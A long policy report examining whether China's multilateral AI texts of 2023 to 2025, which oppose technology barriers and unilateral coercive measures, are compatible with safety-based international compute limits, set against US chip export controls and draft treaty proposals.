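# China's opposition to technology barriers in its multilateral AI texts, and the room it leaves for safety-based compute limits

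## Chip export controls and what a compute limit is

China sets out its multilateral position on access to artificial intelligence (AI) in three texts. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 (the 2023 Initiative) is a national proposal. China then introduced a resolution on AI capacity-building at the United Nations, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024 as resolution 78/311 (the 2024 Resolution). The Global AI Governance Action Plan (the 2025 Action Plan) appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. All three favour wide access to AI. The 2023 Initiative also opposes technological barriers, monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's term for economic pressure by one state or group on another without Security Council authority. This report uses "anti-blockade language" to mean wording that opposes cutting countries off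 from technology.

Chinese officials complain of a blockade by the United States, which since October 2022 has kept its most advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers. Researchers who fear that a future AI system could escape human control have proposed restricting the same chips for everyone. Such a restriction is safety-based because it is meant to prevent a danger to everyone, whereas the American controls are meant to preserve one state's advantage over another. It is hard to tell whether China's objection to the American controls also applies to safety-based limits, partly because phrases like "chip restrictions" cover very different rules.

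### How training uses chips

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems, and the chips that supply it. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, the model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The unit for this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.

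A common approximation puts the total at

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The factor of six comes from counting operations. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. For a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters (400 billion) trained on 4 × 10^13 tokens of text (40 trillion), multiplying six by both numbers gives 9.6 × 10^25, or about 10^26 FLOP. A chip that delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second performs about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days, so the run would occupy about 28,000 chips for that long. That rate is around two-fifths of the rated peak of Nvidia's H100, the chip that most of the literature uses as its yardstick, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

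The formula is rough. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and only that fraction should be counted in the formula. Further training of a finished model adds to the total. A legal limit in FLOP would need rules for counting both.

Better algorithms and data also improve AI systems, but chips are easier to govern. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, that this is because the chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. Production is also concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory,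 and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The same bottleneck that could help an international body count chips can also help a single government withhold them.

Large data centres are also easier to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find those above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is hiding them. The 28,000 chips in the example would stand out, but a hundred chips fit in a shipping container and would be hard to identify. Algorithmic progress lowers the compute that a given capability needs, so a threshold that keeps up must fall towards sizes that are harder to detect.

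### Six measures that go by similar names

A compute limit is any rule that requires notification, testing or a licence for compute above a stated amount, or prohibits it. An export control is a state's rule that prohibits the sale of listed goods or technology abroad, or requires a licence for it. Together, the two terms cover at least six measures.

| Measure | What the rule does | What sets it off |
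|---|---|---|
| Notification threshold | The developer must tell an authority about a training run | Size of the run |
| Testing or licence threshold | The developer must pass tests or obtain permission | Size of the run |
| Ceiling on single training runs | Nobody may train above the figure | Size of the run |
| Ceiling on a country's chip stock | A country may hold chips only up to a total | Chips in the country |
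| Tracking of chips | Makers or owners must report where chips are | Possession of a chip |
| Refusal to export | A state withholds chips from certain buyers | The buyer's country or parent company |

Refusing to export is the only one of these measures that works by denying supply to chosen countries. A government can impose any of the others on its own companies, and a treaty can impose them on all parties at once, though their effects may differ greatly between countries.

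The proposed limits differ by up to a factor of 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name a level of compute above which training would be illegal. Scher and colleagues set it at 10^24 FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10^25, and both Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* at 10^27. The 10^26 FLOP run calculated above would be illegal under the first two proposals and would need a licence under the other two, which both require one from 10^25 FLOP upwards.

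The draft by Scher and colleagues combines several of these measures. Training below 10^22 FLOP is unrestricted. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must get approval and accept monitoring, and training above 10^24 is banned. A new run on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose training they estimate used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal. To enforce the limit, the draft requires new chips to be tracked from the factory and forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, at the speed assumed above, would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

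In practice the measures overlap. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations, and only three include export controls on AI chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues is one of those three, and it lists export controls and sanctions as enforcement tools. A limit that binds every party can therefore still provide for refusing chip exports to states that stay outside it or cheat.

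A single government can also set a ceiling on another country's chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, did this through export licences. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes the rule as combining a worldwide licence requirement with allocations for particular countries, and sorting countries into tiers, with 18 countries in the most favoured tier. No country had agreed to its allocation. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

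### American controls since 2022

The US Commerce Department issued the first of the broad chip controls on 7 October 2022. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has said they are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". This rationale is about US power relative to China's, so it gives no reason to restrict American laboratories.

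A year later, on 17 October 2023, the department tightened the rules. The original test measured the speed of the links between chips, which a manufacturer could reduce without slowing the arithmetic. The new test, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, was performance density, the computing power packed into a given area of silicon. The department also widened the licence requirement to 43 countries, to catch shipments that reached China through third parties, and put 13 more entities on its blacklist. China published the 2023 Initiative the next day. Such a document takes longer than a day to draft, so China was more likely objecting to the 2022 controls than to the new rules.

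In June 2024, days before the General Assembly adopted the 2024 Resolution, the US Treasury proposed rules to restrict American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing and AI. The proposed rules did not cover chip sales.

Washington added more controls between the 2024 Resolution and the 2025 Action Plan, including the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the drafters of the Action Plan could have had in mind. The H200 licences, the order on Anthropic's models and the remote-access rule date from December 2025 or later, so none of the three texts could have been written in response to them, but they test how Beijing applies its language. The H200 licences loosened the controls. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department moved chips of that class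 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) records. The conditions were heavy and included testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

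Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Washington cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but that they held back after guidance from their own government. Some sales followed, and Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from the wider Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November the company said that it had stopped shipping these products to China, but it gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Some 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, Financial Express reported, citing Reuters. At the speed assumed earlier, that is enough for about twenty simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. Beijing's policy of favouring domestic processors is therefore partly responsible for the shortage of American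 chips in China.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a different kind of control, this time on finished models. It barred the American company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so British and Japanese users faced the same restriction as Chinese ones. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The company responded by switching the models off for everybody. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

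The latest chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been renting time on them in data centres abroad, and earlier official guidance had left such services outside export law. The new rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives that amount as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100s. A cluster of that size would take about ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and requires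 licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to American-owned recipients. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has the statutory authority for all of these measures.

Like the safety proposals, the rule has a numerical threshold, but only computing power that goes to companies from listed countries counts toward it. An American or French customer can rent any amount for its own use without reaching the threshold.

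In early December 2026, the US still considered licences for H200-class chips to China case by case, though Nvidia no longer shipped them. The more advanced Blackwell chips remained off limits. Congress was close to going further. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which had not yet passed. One would block the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and another would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The third would require a tracking mechanism on advanced chips sold abroad, to catch those on their way to China. A treaty might use much the same mechanism to check that all parties keep to a compute limit.

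China's foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries said the United States had stretched the idea of national security and interfered in China's trade with other countries.

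Beijing does not reject all export controls. In October 2026 it proposed to ban or license the export of 23 of its own AI technologies, in fields that include chip design and computing clusters, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). When Washington warned businesses about recent Chinese laws, the commerce ministry replied that the provisions in question "do not target any particular country or region", according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The ministry was defending its own government, so its reply should be given somewhat less weight. Still, it appealed to the distinction between singling out particular countries, as a refusal to export does, and treating them all alike, as the other measures do. If China objects to being singled out, does opposing the refusal to export chips also commit it to opposing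 notification, licensing, ceilings and tracking that apply to everyone?

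## What the three texts say about chips and compute

The strongest anti-blockade language is in the 2023 Initiative, which China wrote alone. China needed other governments to agree to the 2024 Resolution, and the 2025 Action Plan came out under the name of a conference.

### The 2023 Initiative

President Xi Jinping announced the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit on China's overseas infrastructure programme held on 17 and 18 October 2023. The English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), is dated 20 October. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023), China's ambassador to the UN, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the Initiative as a General Assembly document under five agenda items, including one on the convention that bans biological weapons.

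Circulating a text to every member state does not commit any of them to it. The Initiative is a statement of Chinese policy backed by the president's authority, but it binds no one, including China. It calls on all countries to cooperate and welcomes companies, research institutes and individuals as participants. It makes eleven suggestions after a short introduction.

Most of the language relevant to chips is in the fourth point. There, China says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It says they should also share knowledge about AI and release AI technologies under open-source terms, so that anyone can use them. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. It also opposes creating barriers and disrupting the global AI supply chain "through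 technological monopolies and unilateral coercive ...".

The word "through" limits China's objection here to barriers that arise by these two means. China does not define "technological monopolies", which could refer to a government that withholds technology, to a company without rivals, such as ASML, or to both.

The Chinese original, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, has qualifiers that the English version lacks. In a literal translation, China opposes drawing lines by ideology or building exclusive groups, and *maliciously* (恶意) obstructing other countries' AI development. It also opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to create *development barriers* (发展壁垒), and *maliciously* cutting off the global AI supply chain. The English version omits "maliciously" both times, shortens "development barriers" to "barriers", and uses "disrupting" for 阻断,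 which means to block or cut off.

Chinese grammar allows two readings of "maliciously". It may limit the objection to obstruction with hostile intent, in which case a rule that governments adopt out of sincere fear of losing control of AI would fall outside it. Or it may only add emphasis, as when someone complains of a "vicious attack" without meaning to excuse milder ones. The emphatic reading seems somewhat more likely, because Chinese officials condemn exclusive groups and coercive measures whatever the motive. Even on the limiting reading, somebody has to judge the motive. American officials say they control chips for national security. Beijing answers that they have stretched that concept, and it could make the same objection to a safety rule it disliked.

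The term "development barriers" is broader than it might seem, because 发展 can refer to the development of a technology as well as to economic development. A ceiling on training runs would certainly be a barrier to developing the largest models.

Foreign diplomats who look up the Initiative in UN records will find the English version. The document containing Zhang's letter lists English as its original language, so the text that entered the record in October 2023 has neither adverb. In November 2025, China (2025) submitted the Chinese and English versions together to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, still with this difference. China had had two years to correct a slip in translation, so either nobody in Beijing noticed the difference or nobody thought it important. An argument that China's wording permits compute limits should therefore not rely heavily on "maliciously".

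In its fifth suggestion, on safety, China proposes a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk, with "tiered and category-based management", which presumably means stricter rules for riskier systems. It says developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and build technologies that others can review, monitor and trace. Regulators could sort systems into tiers by training compute, which is a rough guide to what a model can do. China mentions neither compute nor any other criterion, and it leaves open whether "management" of the top tier could include a ban.

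English readers may underestimate how much of the Initiative is about safety, because Chinese has one word, 安全, for both safety and security. The official 2023 translation uses "secure" in the call for AI that is more "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". The 2025 Action Plan has nearly the same list in Chinese, but its official translation begins the list with "safety". So when China suggests in the Initiative that an international institution should help with issues of AI "development, security, and governance", "security" can cover accidents and loss of control as well as national security.

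China's support for this institution is cautious. It supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" about establishing one but does not suggest what powers it should have. In the Initiative, China also asks for decisions by consensus, a gradual approach, and full respect for differences between countries' policies. Under consensus, any state, including China, could block a limit. China also wants "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries". A single compute ceiling for all countries would satisfy the demand for equal rules but might still leave them with unequal opportunities.

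The Initiative also has a suggestion on "fairness and non-discrimination", which concerns bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender in how developers collect data and design products. This has no obvious bearing on trade in chips. Neither language version of the Initiative mentions chips or compute. The nearest phrase is "the global AI supply chain". Chips are part of that chain, and were probably the part most readers thought of a year after the first broad American controls.

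### The 2024 Resolution

The Resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is the only one of the three texts that other governments have formally agreed to. In it, capacity-building means helping developing countries acquire the skills, institutions and equipment to use AI. The Resolution is a non-binding recommendation, and Bloomberg called it "largely symbolic" in *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024).

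More than 140 countries sponsored the UN General Assembly text. The Assembly's list of sponsors includes the United States and the Netherlands, the home countries of Nvidia and ASML. These governments have a great deal of control over the supply of chips, and their sponsorship is a reason to doubt that the text condemns how they use that control.

The Resolution comes closest to anti-blockade language in its preamble, which gives reasons for the numbered requests that follow. There the Assembly notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI development and global cooperation. This wording probably draws on the 2030 Agenda, the UN's 2015 development programme, in which member states urged one another to refrain from unilateral economic, financial or trade measures that are not in accordance with international law and the Charter and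 that impede development. The Resolution reaffirms the 2030 Agenda as a whole, but its own sentence keeps only the legal test and does not mention economic measures.

Both powers can accept the wording. China regards unilateral coercive measures as unlawful, so it can read the sentence as covering them. The United States considers its export controls lawful and so takes the sentence to refer to other states' conduct. The Assembly did not specify which actions or which states it meant.

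In paragraph 6 the Assembly calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" across the whole life cycle of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. (Razdan, in *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*, gives the first adjective as "free", which would have brought the paragraph closer to a demand for free trade.) A critic of chip controls would naturally cite this paragraph, but it is unclear whether it covers chips. The preamble includes development, sale and procurement in the life cycle, but these are stages in the life of an AI system, and a chip is a component. One can reply that nobody can develop a large system without chips, so discrimination in the chip market makes the AI business environment discriminatory too.

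The words "safe, secure and trustworthy" also narrow the paragraph. A government could argue that a system too dangerous to train is not safe, so the Assembly did not call for an open market in it. The Assembly did not say who decides which systems are safe or define "non-discriminatory".

Three other passages concern access. In paragraph 4, the Assembly asks states to "lift obstacles", partly by expanding access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills. Data centres are infrastructure, but the paragraph's immediate aim is digital connectivity, which suggests that the drafters had internet access in mind at least as much as computing clusters. In paragraph 5, the Assembly encourages the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", a common UN phrase meaning that the owner has to consent, so a company that declines to sell its chips does not contravene the paragraph. In the preamble,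 the Assembly also wants member states to enjoy "equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI, while respecting intellectual property. China had written of equal *rights* to develop AI in the Initiative, but that phrase does not appear here.

The word "barriers" appears in paragraph 8, where it refers to barriers faced by groups such as women, persons with disabilities, Indigenous Peoples and those living in poverty. The remedies are investment, education and training. The paragraph does not address one state's restrictions on another.

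The Assembly also excluded military AI from the Resolution's scope. This gives Washington another reason to think the Resolution doesn't affect its chip controls, which it justifies largely by military advantage. China can answer that the same chips train civilian models, which the Resolution covers. A safety-based compute limit would apply mostly to civilian training runs, so its supporters could not rely on the military exclusion.

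The Resolution covers safety in less detail than the Initiative. The Assembly recognises that AI without adequate safeguards could pose risks, and it encourages states to consider risks as well as benefits when they expand the use of open-source AI and other digital tools. The Resolution lists evaluation and testing among the stages of the AI life cycle, but it does not propose an international testing system or risk tiers, and it does not mention human control. Paragraph 12 supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation, but gives the UN no part in deciding what AI systems anyone may train.

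### The drafting of the Resolution

China announced its plan for a resolution in April 2024, a few weeks after the Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Tao Wang, a spokeswoman for the Chinese mission, said the text would focus on capacity-building and digital divides, according to The Business Standard's *China prepares UN resolution to tap AI for good*. China thus presented the project from the start as help for developing countries and did not mention sanctions.

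Four rounds of consultations followed, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). China and 27 other countries tabled the draft on 25 June as UN General Assembly document A/78/L.86. Its wording matches the text the Assembly adopted six days later, so any bargaining over wording took place before then. No earlier draft appears to be public, so it is unknown whether China's first draft had the Initiative's language on monopolies and coercive measures.

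Still, there are signs of a compromise. The first 28 sponsors included Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, all under heavy American sanctions at the time and unlikely to resist a stronger sentence. The draft also reaffirmed the American resolution of March, repeated its phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", and referred to human rights and intellectual property, all of which suited Washington. China probably gave up an explicit reference to coercive measures to reach consensus, either during the talks or before they began. This is an inference from the finished text, and a leaked early draft could disprove it.

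The US government's own account is consistent with this. Nate Evans, a spokesperson for the US mission, said the day after the adoption that negotiators had shaped the text to "further the vision and approach" of the March resolution. The United States also owed China a favour, because China had co-sponsored the American text in March, at the last minute according to Bloomberg. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) called the co-sponsorship a rare diplomatic victory for the United States. The United States gave up little by supporting China's text in July, since nothing in it clearly required a change to the chip controls.

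The official record of the adoption is the UN General Assembly's *General Assembly official records, 78th session* (2024), document A/78/PV.97. In the parts of his speech that Xinhua quotes, Ambassador Fu Cong, Zhang's successor, focused on development. He said that most people in developing countries could not yet "truly access, use and benefit from AI" and that China had listened to other members' suggestions.

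Fu was blunter with reporters that day. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that he thanked the United States for its positive role, then attacked the US Treasury's proposed curbs on investment in China. "We are firmly opposed to these sanctions," he said. He expected the curbs to divide the world over AI standards and rules, and did not think American actions fostered an inclusive business environment.

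China's ambassador, Fu, thus used the language of paragraph 6 against an American measure on the day the text was adopted. The measure singled out China, and in the remarks ABC News reports, he does not object to rules that apply to every country. He also said that the world needed to take measures to reduce the dangers of AI, although he was discussing its military uses.

Xinhua claimed that the Resolution "fully embodies the core principles" of the 2023 Initiative. That is fair for the principle of helping developing countries. But the Resolution does not oppose exclusive groups, technological monopolies or unilateral coercive measures, so the claim is wrong if that opposition was a core principle of the Initiative.

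### The 2025 Action Plan

It is less clear who wrote the Action Plan. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) names the World AI Conference and its High-Level Meeting as its publishers but never explains who "we" refers to. China Daily (2025) described it as "jointly initiated by China and global partners". The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) treats it as China's own plan, which Premier Li Qiang announced. The published text lists no signatories and records no vote. It is safest to treat it as a Chinese policy document written to win wide approval. Its 13 points call on "all parties" to act but are not binding.

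Its only anti-blockade language is a phrase in point 2, which lists the need to "reduce and remove technology barriers" among ways to promote innovation, without identifying who put the barriers up. The neighbouring items are regulatory coordination, scientific cooperation and the practical use of research, so the barriers could be incompatible national rules as easily as export controls. The Chinese term, 技术壁垒, is also ambiguous. The official English version of the Shanghai Declaration, from the 2024 conference, translates it as "technical barriers", which in trade law usually refers to differing product standards and tests.

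The clause in Point 2 is milder than its 2023 counterpart in the Initiative, but in one respect broader. The Initiative objects to barriers that arise through monopolies and coercion, and Point 2 omits that condition. Read literally, Point 2 could cover even a compute limit that every state had agreed to, which the Initiative's sentence would not easily cover. But the phrase is probably too short to be read so literally, especially in a document that also proposes safety rules.

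The Action Plan is the only one of the three texts to name compute. Point 4 calls for faster construction of "intelligent computing power, data centers and other infrastructure", and for helping the Global South (developing countries) in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". Point 12 encourages the leading AI countries to work with developing ones on AI infrastructure. Both points present compute as something the world needs more of. That is compatible with a ceiling on the compute used in a single training run, because many data centres can serve many users without anyone training a record-size model. It is harder to reconcile with a low ceiling on a country's total stock of chips. A plan that Chinese government departments issued at the 2026 conference again includes better access to computing power, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI*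 (2026).

Point 4 also calls for "a unified computing power standard system". The context suggests the aim is to make equipment from different makers work together. But a treaty that limited compute would need an agreed way to measure it across different kinds of chip, and a common standard might supply one. Point 8 supports a role for international standards bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, which would provide a forum for negotiating the standard.

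Point 5 calls for an "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources", which implies that some resources are sensitive and need not flow freely. A supporter of compute limits could argue that the most advanced chips are sensitive because of what people might train on them, but an American official could use the same argument to defend export controls. The text does not define "sensitive" or say who decides. The rest of the point is about open-source software and its documentation, so the phrase may not apply to hardware.

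The word "chips" occurs once, in point 7, which is about energy and recommends "low-power chips" as a green technology. The Chinese term, 低功耗芯片, makes clear that these are chips that use little electricity, not chips with little computing power. The text also calls for countries to set joint standards for the energy and water efficiency of AI. China is evidently willing to discuss common rules on the physical resources that AI consumes, but an efficiency standard limits only the resources wasted per unit of work and does not cap the total used.

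Point 10, on safety, goes further than anything in the Resolution. It takes up the Initiative's tiered management and risk testing, and adds threat information sharing and emergency response arrangements. Point 12 adds platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments, which a testing threshold might use. The same text also proposes to "explore" traceability systems for AI services to prevent misuse. This proposal covers services that people use and does not amount to support for tracking chips. The 2023 demand that AI always remain under human control is missing, and the nearest substitute is the general aim of "ensuring safety and controllability".

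Point 11 makes the UN "the main channel" for decisions and calls for respecting national sovereignty and differences in development. It supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for "meaningful discussions". The text does not repeat China's 2023 suggestion of an institution to govern AI.

As in 2023, the official English is more categorical than the Chinese. The English calls AI "an international public good", while the Chinese says it *can also be* one (也可以是), which Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, translates as "can also serve as". Withholding AI from anyone would be hard to justify if it already were a public good, but whether it becomes one may depend on how countries develop and govern it. People who know the two Chinese texts only in English will therefore think China's claim to access is somewhat more absolute than it is in the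 original.

The Action Plan does not mention coercive measures, monopolies, exclusive groups or the supply chain. This does not show that China had changed its mind about American controls. China had good reason to leave accusations out of a plan meant to win wide approval, and Ng and Chan (2026) report in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that Xi was still objecting to the "overstretching" of national security at the same conference a year later.

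### The texts side by side

| | 2023 Initiative | 2024 Resolution | 2025 Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of opposition | Exclusive groups that obstruct others' AI; barriers and supply-chain disruption through monopolies and unilateral coercive measures | Concern about actions inconsistent with international law that could hinder AI | "Technology barriers", of no stated kind |
| Parties to blame | No country by name; whoever forms such groups or uses such means | None | None |
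| Mention of compute | None; "AI supply chain" comes closest | None; "infrastructure" comes closest | Computing power and data centres, as things to build; low-power chips, to save energy |
| Safety tools | Risk tiers, testing, human control, traceable technologies | Safeguards, in general terms | Risk tiers, testing, threat-sharing, emergency response, traceable services |
| Who should decide | States by consensus; talks at the UN about an institution | No rule-maker for AI; the UN coordinates development cooperation | The UN as "main channel", with two bodies for discussion |

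None of the three texts addresses compute limits. The omission is unsurprising in the Initiative, since few governments had taken up the idea by October 2023. The Action Plan neither endorses nor opposes compute thresholds, although there were precedents by then. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, since revoked, had required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act placed extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25. Perhaps China had no objection to such thresholds, or perhaps a worldwide limit seemed too remote to mention.

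## The case that the texts rule out compute limits

The case that the three texts rule out a compute limit has to rest on their general principles. Its two claims are that a limit would violate every state's equal right to develop AI and that nobody should trust a safety justification for restricting chips. Chinese officials and scholars make most of these points when they criticise American policy. Extending them to a treaty that China had helped to write is the step most open to challenge.

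### The equal right to develop AI

The argument about rights runs as follows:

1. Every state has an equal right to develop AI.
2. Compute is the means of developing it.
3. The texts ask for more compute everywhere.
4. A ceiling on compute therefore obstructs AI development, whoever imposes it.

The equal right comes from the 2023 Initiative; the 2024 Resolution refers only to "equal opportunities". At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi said that countries must help the Global South and "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026). A global compute ceiling could look like such an injustice because American companies built their largest models without one, and it would stop latecomers from doing the same.

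Fairness is also a theme of China's wider diplomacy. On 17 June 2026 the State Council Information Office held a press conference on a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). A month later Xi gave a speech with nearly the same phrase in its title, "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance". The Chinese title, given in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *【双语】外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference (2026年7月17日)* (2026), uses 公正合理, literally "just and reasonable", which is a little weaker than the English. A limit that leaves some countries behind is hard to call equitable, but it could still be reasonable if the danger were great enough.

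Chinese scholars regard compute as the means of catching up. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai describe American chip policy as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and denying China a "stable source of advanced computing power" that could narrow the gap between the two countries. The formula for training compute supports the view that compute matters for catching up. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens could not exceed about 1.7 × 10^23. A developer could then train a 400-billion-parameter model on only about 420 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the 40 trillion in a run of 10^26 FLOP.

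The 2025 Action Plan calls for more compute and urges faster construction of data centres. On this reading, it would be odd for a government to ask the world to build computing power and also accept a rule against using it at full scale.

The hardest part of the conclusion to defend is "whoever imposes it". In the Initiative, China objects to barriers that arise through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, and a ceiling that states had agreed to seems to involve neither. But an international body would probably enforce the ceiling through the few companies that make advanced chips, and it might use export controls and sanctions, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does. A small country that had to choose between signing and losing its supply of chips could fairly say that it consented because of monopoly and coercion. China's consent would be harder to dismiss,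 because China could refuse to sign and a treaty without it would achieve little.

This argument applies only to some compute limits. A notification threshold takes away no compute, and a testing threshold does so only when a developer fails the tests. The argument applies most strongly to a ceiling on a country's total stock of chips, because that could stop a government from building the data centres that the Action Plan calls for.

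A right to develop AI also does not have to be a right to develop it at any scale. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China has ratified, gives every state the right for its nationals to fish on the high seas, subject to conservation rules. A catch limit that applies to everyone restricts that right without abolishing it.

China's offers to developing countries fit this narrower idea of the right. In the July speech Xi promised them 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, centres for AI applications with six regional groupings, and access for 30 countries to MAZU, a weather-warning system that uses AI. In September he proposed an open-source AI initiative to the BRICS group of large emerging economies and announced a shared cloud platform, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference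 on September 14, 2026* (2026). These offers would mostly help countries use AI, and none appears to require a record-size training run.

A defender of the strict reading can reply that what China offers to others says little about what it wants for itself, since Chinese companies do train very large models. The comparison with fishing also breaks down. Ten small catches add up to a large one, but ten models trained with 10^24 FLOP each do not add up to one model trained with 10^25. If the larger model can do things that the smaller ones cannot, a ceiling removes a whole class of technology. The ceiling would also have to fall as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a ceiling meant to hold ability constant would fall tenfold in a little over three years. (The best models allowed under it would be no weaker than before, so this complaint is less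 serious than it sounds.)

The reply shows that a ceiling would require a great sacrifice. But if every country makes that sacrifice, it is hard to say that any of them has lost an *equal* right. The Initiative also demands that AI always remain under human control. If nobody could control a system above a certain size, this demand would conflict with the right to develop AI. The strict reading requires the right to prevail, but the Initiative does not say which should.

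### Security as a pretext

Someone who accepted compute limits in principle might still distrust the people who propose them. The United States has given different reasons over time for acting against Chinese AI. In October 2022 it cited China's military. In April 2026 American officials accused China over the intellectual property of AI laboratories, and China's Foreign Ministry told Washington to stop its "technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

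The complaint in July was about distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released its Kimi K3 model. A reporter told China's Ministry of Commerce that senior American officials had accused Chinese companies of "stealing" intellectual property and threatened an investigation and possible sanctions (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*). By 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency had issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to the ministry's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory on Chinese AI* (2026).

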